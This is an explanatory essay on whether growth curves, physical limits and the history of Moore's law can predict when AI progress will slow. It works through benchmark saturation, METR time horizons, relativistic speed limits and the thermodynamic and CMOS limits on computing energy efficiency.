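# Physical limits and the end of Moore's law as analogies for AI progress

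## The arguments and the curves behind them

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on the shape of a line on a graph. Some measure of AI progress has risen steadily for years. One person extends the line and concludes that AI will soon reach an important level, such as being able to do most office work. Another answers that nothing grows forever, so the line has to bend at some point and may do so before AI reaches that level.

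Both camps draw on physics and the history of technology. People who expect a limit point out that a falling object gains speed but can never pass the speed of light. They also cite the airspeed record, which climbed for decades and then levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. People who expect more growth can cite Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who observed in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) that manufacturers were still far from the smallest devices that the charge of the electron and the structure of atoms permit. They can also cite solar power, where official forecasters predicted a levelling-off year after year while installations kept growing. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses both aircraft and solar power in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He grants that all exponentials eventually turn into S-curves ("sigmoids") but denies that this tells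 anyone when.

### Exponentials, S-curves and faster growth

Exponential growth is growth by the same factor in each equal period, so that the quantity has a constant doubling time. The formula is

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Here x(t) is the quantity at time t, x0 is its size at the start, and d is the doubling time. After ten doubling times the quantity is 1,024 times as large. A doubling time of seven months means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and one of 3.6 months means a factor of ten. Forecasters usually draw such quantities on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same number. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which they extend to predict later values.

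An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The total number of cases in an epidemic is the classic example. At first, almost everyone whom an infected person meets can still catch the disease, so cases multiply by a steady factor. Later the infected mostly meet people who have already had it. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−t0)))

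K is the ceiling, r sets how fast the quantity grows at first, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The time t0 is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, and the quantity is at half its ceiling. Long before t0, the term containing e is much larger than the 1 beside it, so the formula is approximately an exponential with a doubling time of 0.69/r. The proportional growth rate at any moment is r(1 − x/K), so a quantity at 1 per cent of its ceiling still grows at 99 per cent of its original rate.

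The table shows three quantities that start at 1 with nearly the same initial doubling time. One has no ceiling, and the other two have ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
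| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |

After six doubling times the two S-curves differ by 6 per cent, although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other. Actual measurements of AI are much noisier. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, puts the historical error on its ability estimates at about a factor of two in each direction. In the table, the curve with the low ceiling does not fall a factor of two below the exponential until step ten, when it is already halfway to its ceiling, though a long run of data points would reveal the bend somewhat sooner. METR does not fit S-curves to its own data because, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

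A good exponential fit suggests that the quantity is well below its ceiling for now, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is ten times higher or a million times higher. Even raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the slowdown by only about ten doubling times, which is a little under six years if each doubling takes seven months.

Some quantities grow faster than exponentially. Their doubling time shrinks, so their line curves upward on a logarithmic scale. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so the curve must stop describing it before that date. METR found that an exponential described its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola. But the pace has changed. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on METR's figures,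 puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. The doubling time has therefore shortened, but a single change doesn't show that it will keep shrinking, because an exponential followed by a steeper one would fit just as well.

### Moore's law

Both camps argue most over Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a leading chip doubles at a regular interval. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) reported that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is about the rate since then.

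Moore drew his 1965 line through only five points, according to *1965*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of the chip. The same entry calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry came to treat it as a target, so the "law" was never a law of nature. *Moore's Law proposed*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, notes that Moore never gave the often-quoted figure of 18 months.

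### What the AI graphs plot

Moore counted the components on a chip. AI progress has no unit that simple, and people who talk about it may mean any of several quantities.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. *Trends in AI*, a set of figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts its growth at five times a year for frontier language models, a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI also finds that training compute across AI more broadly has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more. Because compute is an input, its curve doesn't measure what developers are getting from it.

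Benchmark scores measure output. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. No model can score more than 100 per cent, so the curve for any benchmark must flatten if models keep improving. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. Because the flattening comes from the test, it does not prove that AI itself is reaching a limit, as Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026).

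The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this problem. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, with a method that Epoch AI took from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

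C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, then in an example from Lewis, a model that scores 27 per cent is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88 per cent is two units above it, so they are three units apart. Epoch fits all the scores at once to get a value of C for each model, then stretches the scale by convention. At launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given 130 points and GPT-5 150. The zero is arbitrary, as on a Celsius thermometer, so a model at 150 is not "15 per cent more capable" than one at 130. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

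METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and finds the point where that chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

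METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on the measure far overstate what AI can do in real research work.

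In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend was a little less than two doublings a year. Extending that trend gave a forecast of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes raising this forecast to 24 hours in case the recent faster pace was the true one. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth was in the predicted direction, but the long-run trend was probably too slow.

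Developers also follow pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan published the curve for the AI company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

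These measures can give opposite impressions of the same years. The ECI rises roughly in a straight line, which looks like steady improvement, while time horizons curve upward ever more steeply. Lewis argues that the two graphs are essentially the same graph with a different vertical axis, because the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in step with the ECI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If every extra minute represented the same gain in ability, that single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down are therefore claims about a chosen measure.

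### What the limit argument needs

"Nothing grows forever" becomes a forecast only when someone specifies a level on the graph, H. The argument is then that the trend has a limit, so it will stop before H. Four things must be true for that conclusion to follow.

1. The limit is real.
2. It applies to the quantity on the graph.
3. It lies below H.
4. Nothing can replace the method that the limit blocks.

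Some limit surely exists, since the universe is finite. Claims about a particular limit are less certain, and analogies can suggest limits that don't exist. In 1965, Moore, who had a doctorate in physical chemistry, compared the share of working chips in a batch to the yield of a chemical reaction, which equilibrium often limits. He concluded that chips faced no such barrier and that engineering effort alone could raise their yield.

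A real limit may also apply to something other than the plotted quantity. For example, training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips and electricity indefinitely, but the graph may show time horizons instead. Developers can also lengthen time horizons by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given AI capability with less computation. A cap on compute therefore caps time horizons only if these improvements run out or prove too small. Similarly, benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, but that does not put a ceiling on ability.

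The argument also depends on how high the limit is. An ultimate limit is a bound from the laws of physics that no technology can pass. The binding limit is the constraint that stops growth first, and it may be far below the ultimate limit. Proving that an ultimate limit exists doesn't support the sceptic's argument if H is below the binding limit. For example, if H is 700, the S-curve in the table with a ceiling of 1,000 bends as the sceptic said it would, but it still passes H less than two doubling times later than the pure exponential.

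In practice nobody knows where H is. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that extending a steady line for a year or two often works reasonably well. But it argues that nobody can say which height on the line corresponds to which ability in the world. Without knowing an ability's height, a forecaster cannot extend the line to date its arrival, and a sceptic cannot show that the ceiling is below it.

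Finally, a trend can continue after one method reaches its limit if another method replaces it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based a general theory on such successions. Several kinds of engine raised the airspeed record in turn, each improving until it reached its limit and a better one took over, but the replacements stopped when nobody was willing to pay for the next.

Moore's 1975 paper is a good example of a careful limit argument. Moore split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "cleverness", chiefly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore judged that cleverness was close to its limit, with at most another factor of four to come. This limit was real and near, but it applied to only one of the three causes. The other two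 together gave a factor of 640, which is a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one about every 21 months. That is close to the new pace Moore predicted, a doubling every two years, and even at that pace he expected chips with several million components within ten years.

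## A falling object and the speed of light

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the growing revenue of AI companies is perhaps the most direct evidence that AI will make up a large share of the economy within a decade. In a May 2026 comment on the post, Yarrow Bouchard made the speed-of-light argument with a car instead of a falling object. Bouchard wrote that if a driver steps on the accelerator and the trend is extended indefinitely, the car will also exceed the speed of light. Nobody makes that forecast, because people think about what makes a car speed up and what holds it back.

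Bouchard then extended Anthropic's revenue trend. The company's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, a factor of 300 in three years. At that pace, it would reach $9 trillion in three more years and $2.7 quadrillion three years after that, about 24 times the world economy's current annual output. A sandwich chain growing at 15 per cent a year would also eventually outgrow the present American economy (Bouchard says within 30 years, but at that rate it would take about 60). Nobody would take that as evidence that the chain is about to invent human-level AI, and Bouchard argues that Anthropic's enormous projected revenue is no evidence that Anthropic will invent it either.

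The conclusion is that a forecast of a continuing trend needs an account of what causes the trend. Bouchard quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who warned in a TED talk against "explanationless theories". Without a "hard-to-vary account" of the cause, Deutsch says, "you're being told a wizard did it". An account is hard to vary when nobody can change its details at will and still fit the facts.

Another commenter replied that nobody had proposed extending the line forever. If AI companies were earning $10 trillion a year and still growing quickly, that alone would be a strong sign of general AI, and the trend would have to continue for only about three more years to get there. This reply is fair, and it means that how far the trend is extrapolated matters. A car at motorway speed would have to go about ten million times faster to reach the speed of light.

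### Newton's line and Einstein's curve

Near the ground, gravity adds 9.81 metres per second to a falling object's speed every second. For an object dropped from rest, Newton's formula is

v = g·t

Here v is the speed, t is the time since the drop, and g is 9.81 m/s². The speed of light, c, is 299,792 km/s, so the line reaches it at t = c/g, which is 30.6 million seconds, or about 354 days. A car that goes from 0 to 100 km/h in ten seconds has a little over a quarter of this acceleration, so its line reaches c after about 3.4 years.

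At such speeds Newton's formula is wrong. In Einstein's theory of relativity, a steady force still adds the same momentum every second, but momentum is no longer simply mass times speed. It is mass times speed divided by √(1 − v²/c²), and this divisor shrinks towards zero as v approaches c. For an object under a steady force equal to its weight on Earth, the momentum per kilogram after a time t is g·t, so

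v / √(1 − v²/c²) = g·t

Solving for v gives

v = g·t / √(1 + (g·t/c)²)

While g·t is small compared with c, the square root is almost exactly 1, so the speed is almost exactly g·t, as in Newtonian mechanics. After 354 days, g·t equals c and the speed is c/√2, or 0.71c. The square root is always larger than g·t/c, so the speed stays below c however long the force lasts.

### What stops a real fall

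No real fall lasts 354 days at constant acceleration. By Newton's formula, the object would have to fall 4.6 trillion km, about 31,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, with no air and with gravity at full surface strength all the way down.

Air stops the acceleration within seconds. Drag grows with the square of the speed, so at some point it equals the object's weight, and the speed then stays constant. This terminal speed is

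v_T = √(2·m·g / (ρ·C·A))

where m is the object's mass, ρ is the density of the air, A is the area that faces the airflow, and C is a number that depends on the object's shape. Take a skydiver of 80 kg who falls flat, with C·A about 0.43 m², through air of 1.2 kg per cubic metre. The terminal speed is 55 m/s, or about 200 km/h. Three seconds after the jump the skydiver is falling at 27 m/s, close to the 29 m/s that Newton's formula gives without air. After ten seconds the two figures are 52 and 98. After fifteen the skydiver is within 1 per cent of terminal speed, which is less than one five-millionth of the speed of light.

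If light travelled ten times faster, the skydiver would still level off at 55 m/s after the same few seconds. The speed of light is a real limit, but the air and the skydiver's body set the limit that matters in this fall, and that limit can change. Cutting C·A to a quarter, such as by falling head first in a streamlined suit, would double the terminal speed. Thinner air also raises it. In 2012 Felix Baumgartner jumped from about 39 km up and reached roughly 377 m/s before the denser air below slowed his fall.

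Even without any air, an object falling to Earth cannot get anywhere near the speed of light. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so a longer drop adds less and less. An object that starts from rest one Earth radius above the surface (6,371 km up) arrives at 7.9 km/s. One that starts from rest extremely far away arrives at

v = √(2·g·R) = 11.2 km/s

where R is the Earth's radius. This is about 1/27,000 of the speed of light, and Newton's formula is still right there to about one part in a billion. A physicist in 1900, five years before Einstein published the theory, could have worked out both the 11.2 km/s and the skydiver's 55 m/s.

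Air resistance also limits a car's speed. The engine power needed to overcome it grows with the cube of the speed, so an ordinary car stops accelerating at around 200 km/h, and doubling its power raises that by only about a quarter. Forecasts made in the 1950s and 1960s by extrapolating the historical rise in travel speed also failed because of engineering and money, not relativity.

In one respect, the comparison makes AI trends look further from physical limits than they are. A falling object gains the same *amount* of speed each second, while quantities such as training compute grow by the same *factor* each year. On Newton's line, getting from 11.2 km/s to the speed of light takes about 27,000 times as long as getting from rest to 11.2 km/s. A quantity that keeps doubling grows by a factor of 27,000 in under fifteen doublings, which is less than nine years if each takes seven months.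 So a limit that looks very remote, as the physical limits on computation do, can still be relevant to an exponential that continues for a few decades.

### Speed has a ceiling and energy does not

An object under a steady force never stops gaining energy, even though its speed barely changes after the first few years. Its kinetic energy, the energy it has because it is moving, is

E = m·c²·(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

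The table follows one object under the same steady force as before.

| Time | Speed by Newton's formula | Actual speed | Kinetic energy, in units of m·c² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 0.10c | 0.0995c | 0.005 |
| 354 days | 1c | 0.707c | 0.41 |
| 1.9 years | 2c | 0.894c | 1.24 |
| 4.8 years | 5c | 0.981c | 4.10 |
| 9.7 years | 10c | 0.995c | 9.05 |

When an object accelerates from 0.9c to 0.99c, its speed rises by 10 per cent, but its kinetic energy rises almost fivefold. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, takes in protons that are already very close to the speed of light and raises their energy about fifteenfold. Their speed rises by only about two parts in a million, so the energy gain would barely show on a graph of speed.

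Graphs of benchmark scores, which stop at 100 per cent, have the same defect. FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each turning a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. The best model then scored about 5 per cent, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3 per cent, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. On its page of sample problems, Epoch AI suggested at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

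The scores then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13 per cent, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 38 per cent. QbitAI reports that by September 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.0 per cent, Claude Fable 5 90.2 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 97.6 per cent. Astra also solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

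Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If no one could have got credit for any of those 19 problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent on the original version. That is a worst case, since a model can sometimes give the intended answer to a badly worded question. Still, the highest achievable score on the original version may have been well below 100 per cent, much as a skydiver's top speed is well below the speed of light. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation for the rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems, yet GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the ones OpenAI could not see.

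Once a model scores 97.6 per cent, we can learn almost nothing more about its ability from the score. Two of the test's 43 problems are public, and 97.6 per cent means 40 right answers out of the other 41. In the logistic formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), suppose that α is 1 for this test and that a model's capability, C, rises by two units. A model that began at 27 per cent would then score 73 per cent, which is 19 more problems. A model that began at 97.6 per cent would reach 99.7 per cent, an expected gain of less than one problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so a much better hacker could score no higher.

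The two ceilings have the same mathematics. Physicists sometimes replace speed with rapidity, φ, which has no upper limit and is defined by v/c = tanh φ. The function tanh is a logistic curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Rapidity is therefore related to speed as the capability C is related to a test score.

Unlike the speed of light, the ceiling on a test comes from the test itself, and anyone can write a harder one. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August. A model has to write a proof that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent, and four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. Astra therefore scored 97.6 per cent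 on one mathematics test and 3 per cent on another in the same month, and neither score measures its overall mathematical ability. The low score also partly reflects the work of making a proof checkable by computer. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code.

The ECI has no ceiling of this kind, so it can still separate models that have nearly perfect scores on the older tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and at 170 on a mathematics-only version of the index. But if a model answered every question in the index's benchmarks correctly, the formula would give no finite value for its capability, so the index depends on a supply of harder tests.

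An uncapped scale can also be hard to interpret. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Anyone who wants to know when AI will do a certain job has to measure its performance on that job.

### When a particular trend will end

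The speed of light limit shows that a trend won't necessarily continue forever just because it has continued so far, but few AI forecasts assume otherwise. Most extend a trend by a few years, so they depend on whether something will stop it in that time.

Bouchard gives a better example, also with a car. A driver who has covered 100 metres but has a wall 10 metres ahead cannot count on covering another 100. This forecast works because the driver can see the wall. People disagree about whether AI is near a limit, and pointing out that limits exist does not settle the disagreement.

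Deutsch's demand for a causal account therefore applies to both sides. Someone who says growth will continue should explain what drives it, and someone who says it will stop before a certain level should explain what will stop it there. Scott Alexander agrees in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process behind it. For the skydiver, this takes a few numbers and one formula. Alexander thinks AI forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost to build, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data or why models improve so predictably with more computation and data. AI may also speed up the research that improves it, whereas a falling object doesn't strengthen the gravity that pulls it down.

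Bouchard's most useful evidence about timing comes from a leaked document rather than from relativity. According to the document, Anthropic expected revenue of about $150 billion in 2029, five times its level in spring 2026, whereas extending the three-year trend gives 300 times that level. Bouchard also offered to bet $20, payable to charity, that Anthropic's annualised revenue would still be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. If the trend held, revenue would have passed that level by then.

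## How far computing is from the limits of physics

Physics limits computers in at least four ways. Erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat, a given amount of energy allows only so many operations per second, a given space holds only so much information, and no signal travels faster than light. Any of these limits may matter little to the next decade of chips, depending on how far chips are from it and how fast they are approaching it.

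### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1) releases at least this much heat:

E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K) the minimum is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5×10²⁰ bits. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why erasing a bit requires energy. The laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, so when a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about its old value has to go somewhere. If it leaves the computer's memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

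Current AI chips use far more energy per operation than this minimum. The June 2026 datasheet from the chip maker NVIDIA lists 35 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers for its Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI). NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per chip in a comparison for one configuration. At that power, the chip performs 1.9×10¹³ operations per joule, so each operation takes 51 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules), about 18 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. For a complete 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these chips, NVIDIA's figures give 71 fJ per operation. All of these figures assume peak speed, which real workloads rarely reach.

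The factor of 18 million is only a loose comparison, because an arithmetic operation erases more than one bit. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) reason that an operation on two 8-bit numbers loses at least eight bits, because it produces only one 8-bit number. They round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. If each operation erases ten bits, Rubin's 8-bit operations use about 3.6 million times the minimum energy.

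The gap depends heavily on the unit of computation. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy used by a single logic gate at 10³ to 10⁶ times Landauer's limit, but puts the energy AI hardware uses per token, the word fragment that a language model writes at each step, at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the limit. It attributes the difference to the roughly 10¹² operations needed for each token. An algorithm that needed fewer operations would narrow the per-token gap without any change to the chip.

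Moving data also takes more energy than arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation takes about 150 fJ, sending one bit across a chip takes 600 fJ, and fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5,000 fJ. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as an operation on it, so chip designers try to use each fetched number many times. Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for moving data, because moving a bit erases nothing.

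Reliability raises the minimum too. If the energy barrier that holds a bit in place is only kT ln 2, thermal motion is as likely as not to flip it. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum for error-free logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (aJ, 10⁻¹⁸ joules), per transistor switch. It calculates that a state-of-the-art transistor uses 30 to 50 aJ per switch, which is only about a hundred times that practical minimum but 10,000 to 17,000 times Landauer's minimum for a bit. The rest of the 18-million-fold gap, a factor of between 1,000 and 2,000, arises because one operation involves many switches and the wires between them.

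### Speed, memory and distance

Landauer's limit is about the energy that a computer gives off. Lloyd's limit is about the energy that it contains, including the energy locked up in its mass. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The number of operations per second is therefore at most

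2E / (π·ħ)

One kilogram of matter contains 9×10¹⁶ joules of energy (E = mc²), enough for at most 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each one slows down in proportion.

Lloyd does not suggest that anyone could build such a machine. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at about 600 million degrees. Removing errors would take 4×10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun, even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong. A less extreme version stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and reaches about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

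Lloyd also estimated that Moore's law would take 250 years to reach the limit. Computers of the time performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second, forty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below it. Lloyd thought it "highly unlikely" that the trend would continue that long. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, attributes a figure of 150 years to Lloyd, but 250 fits the arithmetic better, since forty orders of magnitude are 133 doublings.

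The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a similar bound on memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2π·R·E / (ħ·c·ln 2)

bits. For one kilogram in one litre, this is about 1.6×10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and Lloyd's estimate for a litre of hot radiation with the same energy is much lower, at 2×10³¹ bits. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, or 2.3×10¹² bits, so even the lower figure is 63 doublings away.

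The speed of light is a much more practical constraint. Light in a vacuum travels 16 cm in one clock cycle of NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chip. Electrical signals in a chip's wires are slower, and Markov notes that one cycle is already far too short for a signal to cross a whole chip. Light in a glass fibre takes 2.5 microseconds, or about 4,600 H100 cycles, to cover 500 metres of a data centre, and 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km.

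These delays limit how soon one part of a data centre can use another part's results, but not how many operations the data centre performs in total. Developers can work around the delays when the parts seldom need to communicate, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres.

### Loose limits and tight ones

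Markov's review sorts these limits by where they come from. Some are fundamental, like Landauer's limit and the speed of light. Others come from a material, such as how well copper conducts, or from a device, such as the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off. Others come from a circuit or from a whole system, including its software. Markov also distinguishes loose limits from tight ones, which practical machines can come close to. Lloyd's limit is so loose that it doesn't constrain any practical computer.

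Markov's example of a reasonably tight limit comes from signal delay. Suppose that many processors on a flat chip share a calculation, and that in one time step each can do at most one operation and a signal can reach the next processor. After t time steps, the processor with the answer can have received signals only from processors within a distance of t. There are about t² of these, and each has done at most t operations, so at most about t³ operations can have contributed to the answer. A calculation of a trillion operations therefore takes at least about 10,000 time steps, however many processors share it. Stacking processors in three dimensions reduces this minimum to about 1,000.

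Limits can also be tighter together than separately. Kumar (2015) combined Landauer's limit with quantum mechanics in *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* and found that the smallest possible switch would be about 1.5 nanometres wide and take 0.04 trillionths of a second to operate. A chip full of such switches running at top speed would give off 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre, about 600 times as much as the surface of the Sun. An H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre. Chips would therefore become too hot to cool long before designers reached either limit.

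Engineers have got around some limits altogether. They printed finer features on chips than the diffraction of light seemed to permit, and when the insulating layer in transistors was only a few atoms thick and leaked current, they switched to fin-shaped transistors with a thicker layer. Markov advises examining the assumptions behind a limit. Landauer's limit is based on the assumption that the computer erases information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can in principle avoid erasing information by using only reversible steps, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs.

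Reversible chips would also have to recover the energy in their circuits. An ordinary chip charges a wire suddenly and later discharges it, losing the energy as heat. If the charge flows in gradually, the circuit loses less and can return most of the energy to the power supply. Frank and Edwards (2023) calculate in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* that this could improve efficiency by up to about 400 times, with the largest gains at low power. These circuits run more slowly, but Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that AI work divides easily among many processors, so a data centre could use more of the slower chips and still save energy. It would have to buy the extra chips, and the 400-fold gain comes from calculations rather than a working processor.

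### The limit for today's transistors

Nearly all current chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) circuits, which do not recover this energy. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such chips could become. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

E is the energy per operation, Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors switched, each with one wire to charge. C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre takes per volt), L is the average wire length, and V is the supply voltage.

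The estimate uses a range for each quantity. V is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at once, so N is at least 30. Its range extends to 3,000 to allow for control circuits and other overheads. With every quantity in the middle of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 0.05 fJ. Repeated random draws from the ranges give a central estimate of 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.2 fJ per operation, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction.

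The H100 does not have a 4-bit mode, so Ho and colleagues converted the limit to 16-bit numbers. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, since simple multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. This gives a limit of 2.9×10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4×10¹². In a summary of the paper, they estimate that efficiency could still improve 50- to 1,000-fold.

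The table repeats the calculation for Rubin. It converts headroom into years using the 40 per cent annual improvement reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a figure Epoch AI still gives in 2026.

| Number format | Rubin, operations per joule | Estimated CMOS limit | Headroom | Years at 40 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.9×10¹³ | 4.7×10¹⁵ | 240-fold | 16 |
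| 16-bit | 2.2×10¹² | 2.9×10¹⁴ | 130-fold | 15 |

With the factor-of-five uncertainty, the 4-bit figure could be anywhere from 12 to 21 years.

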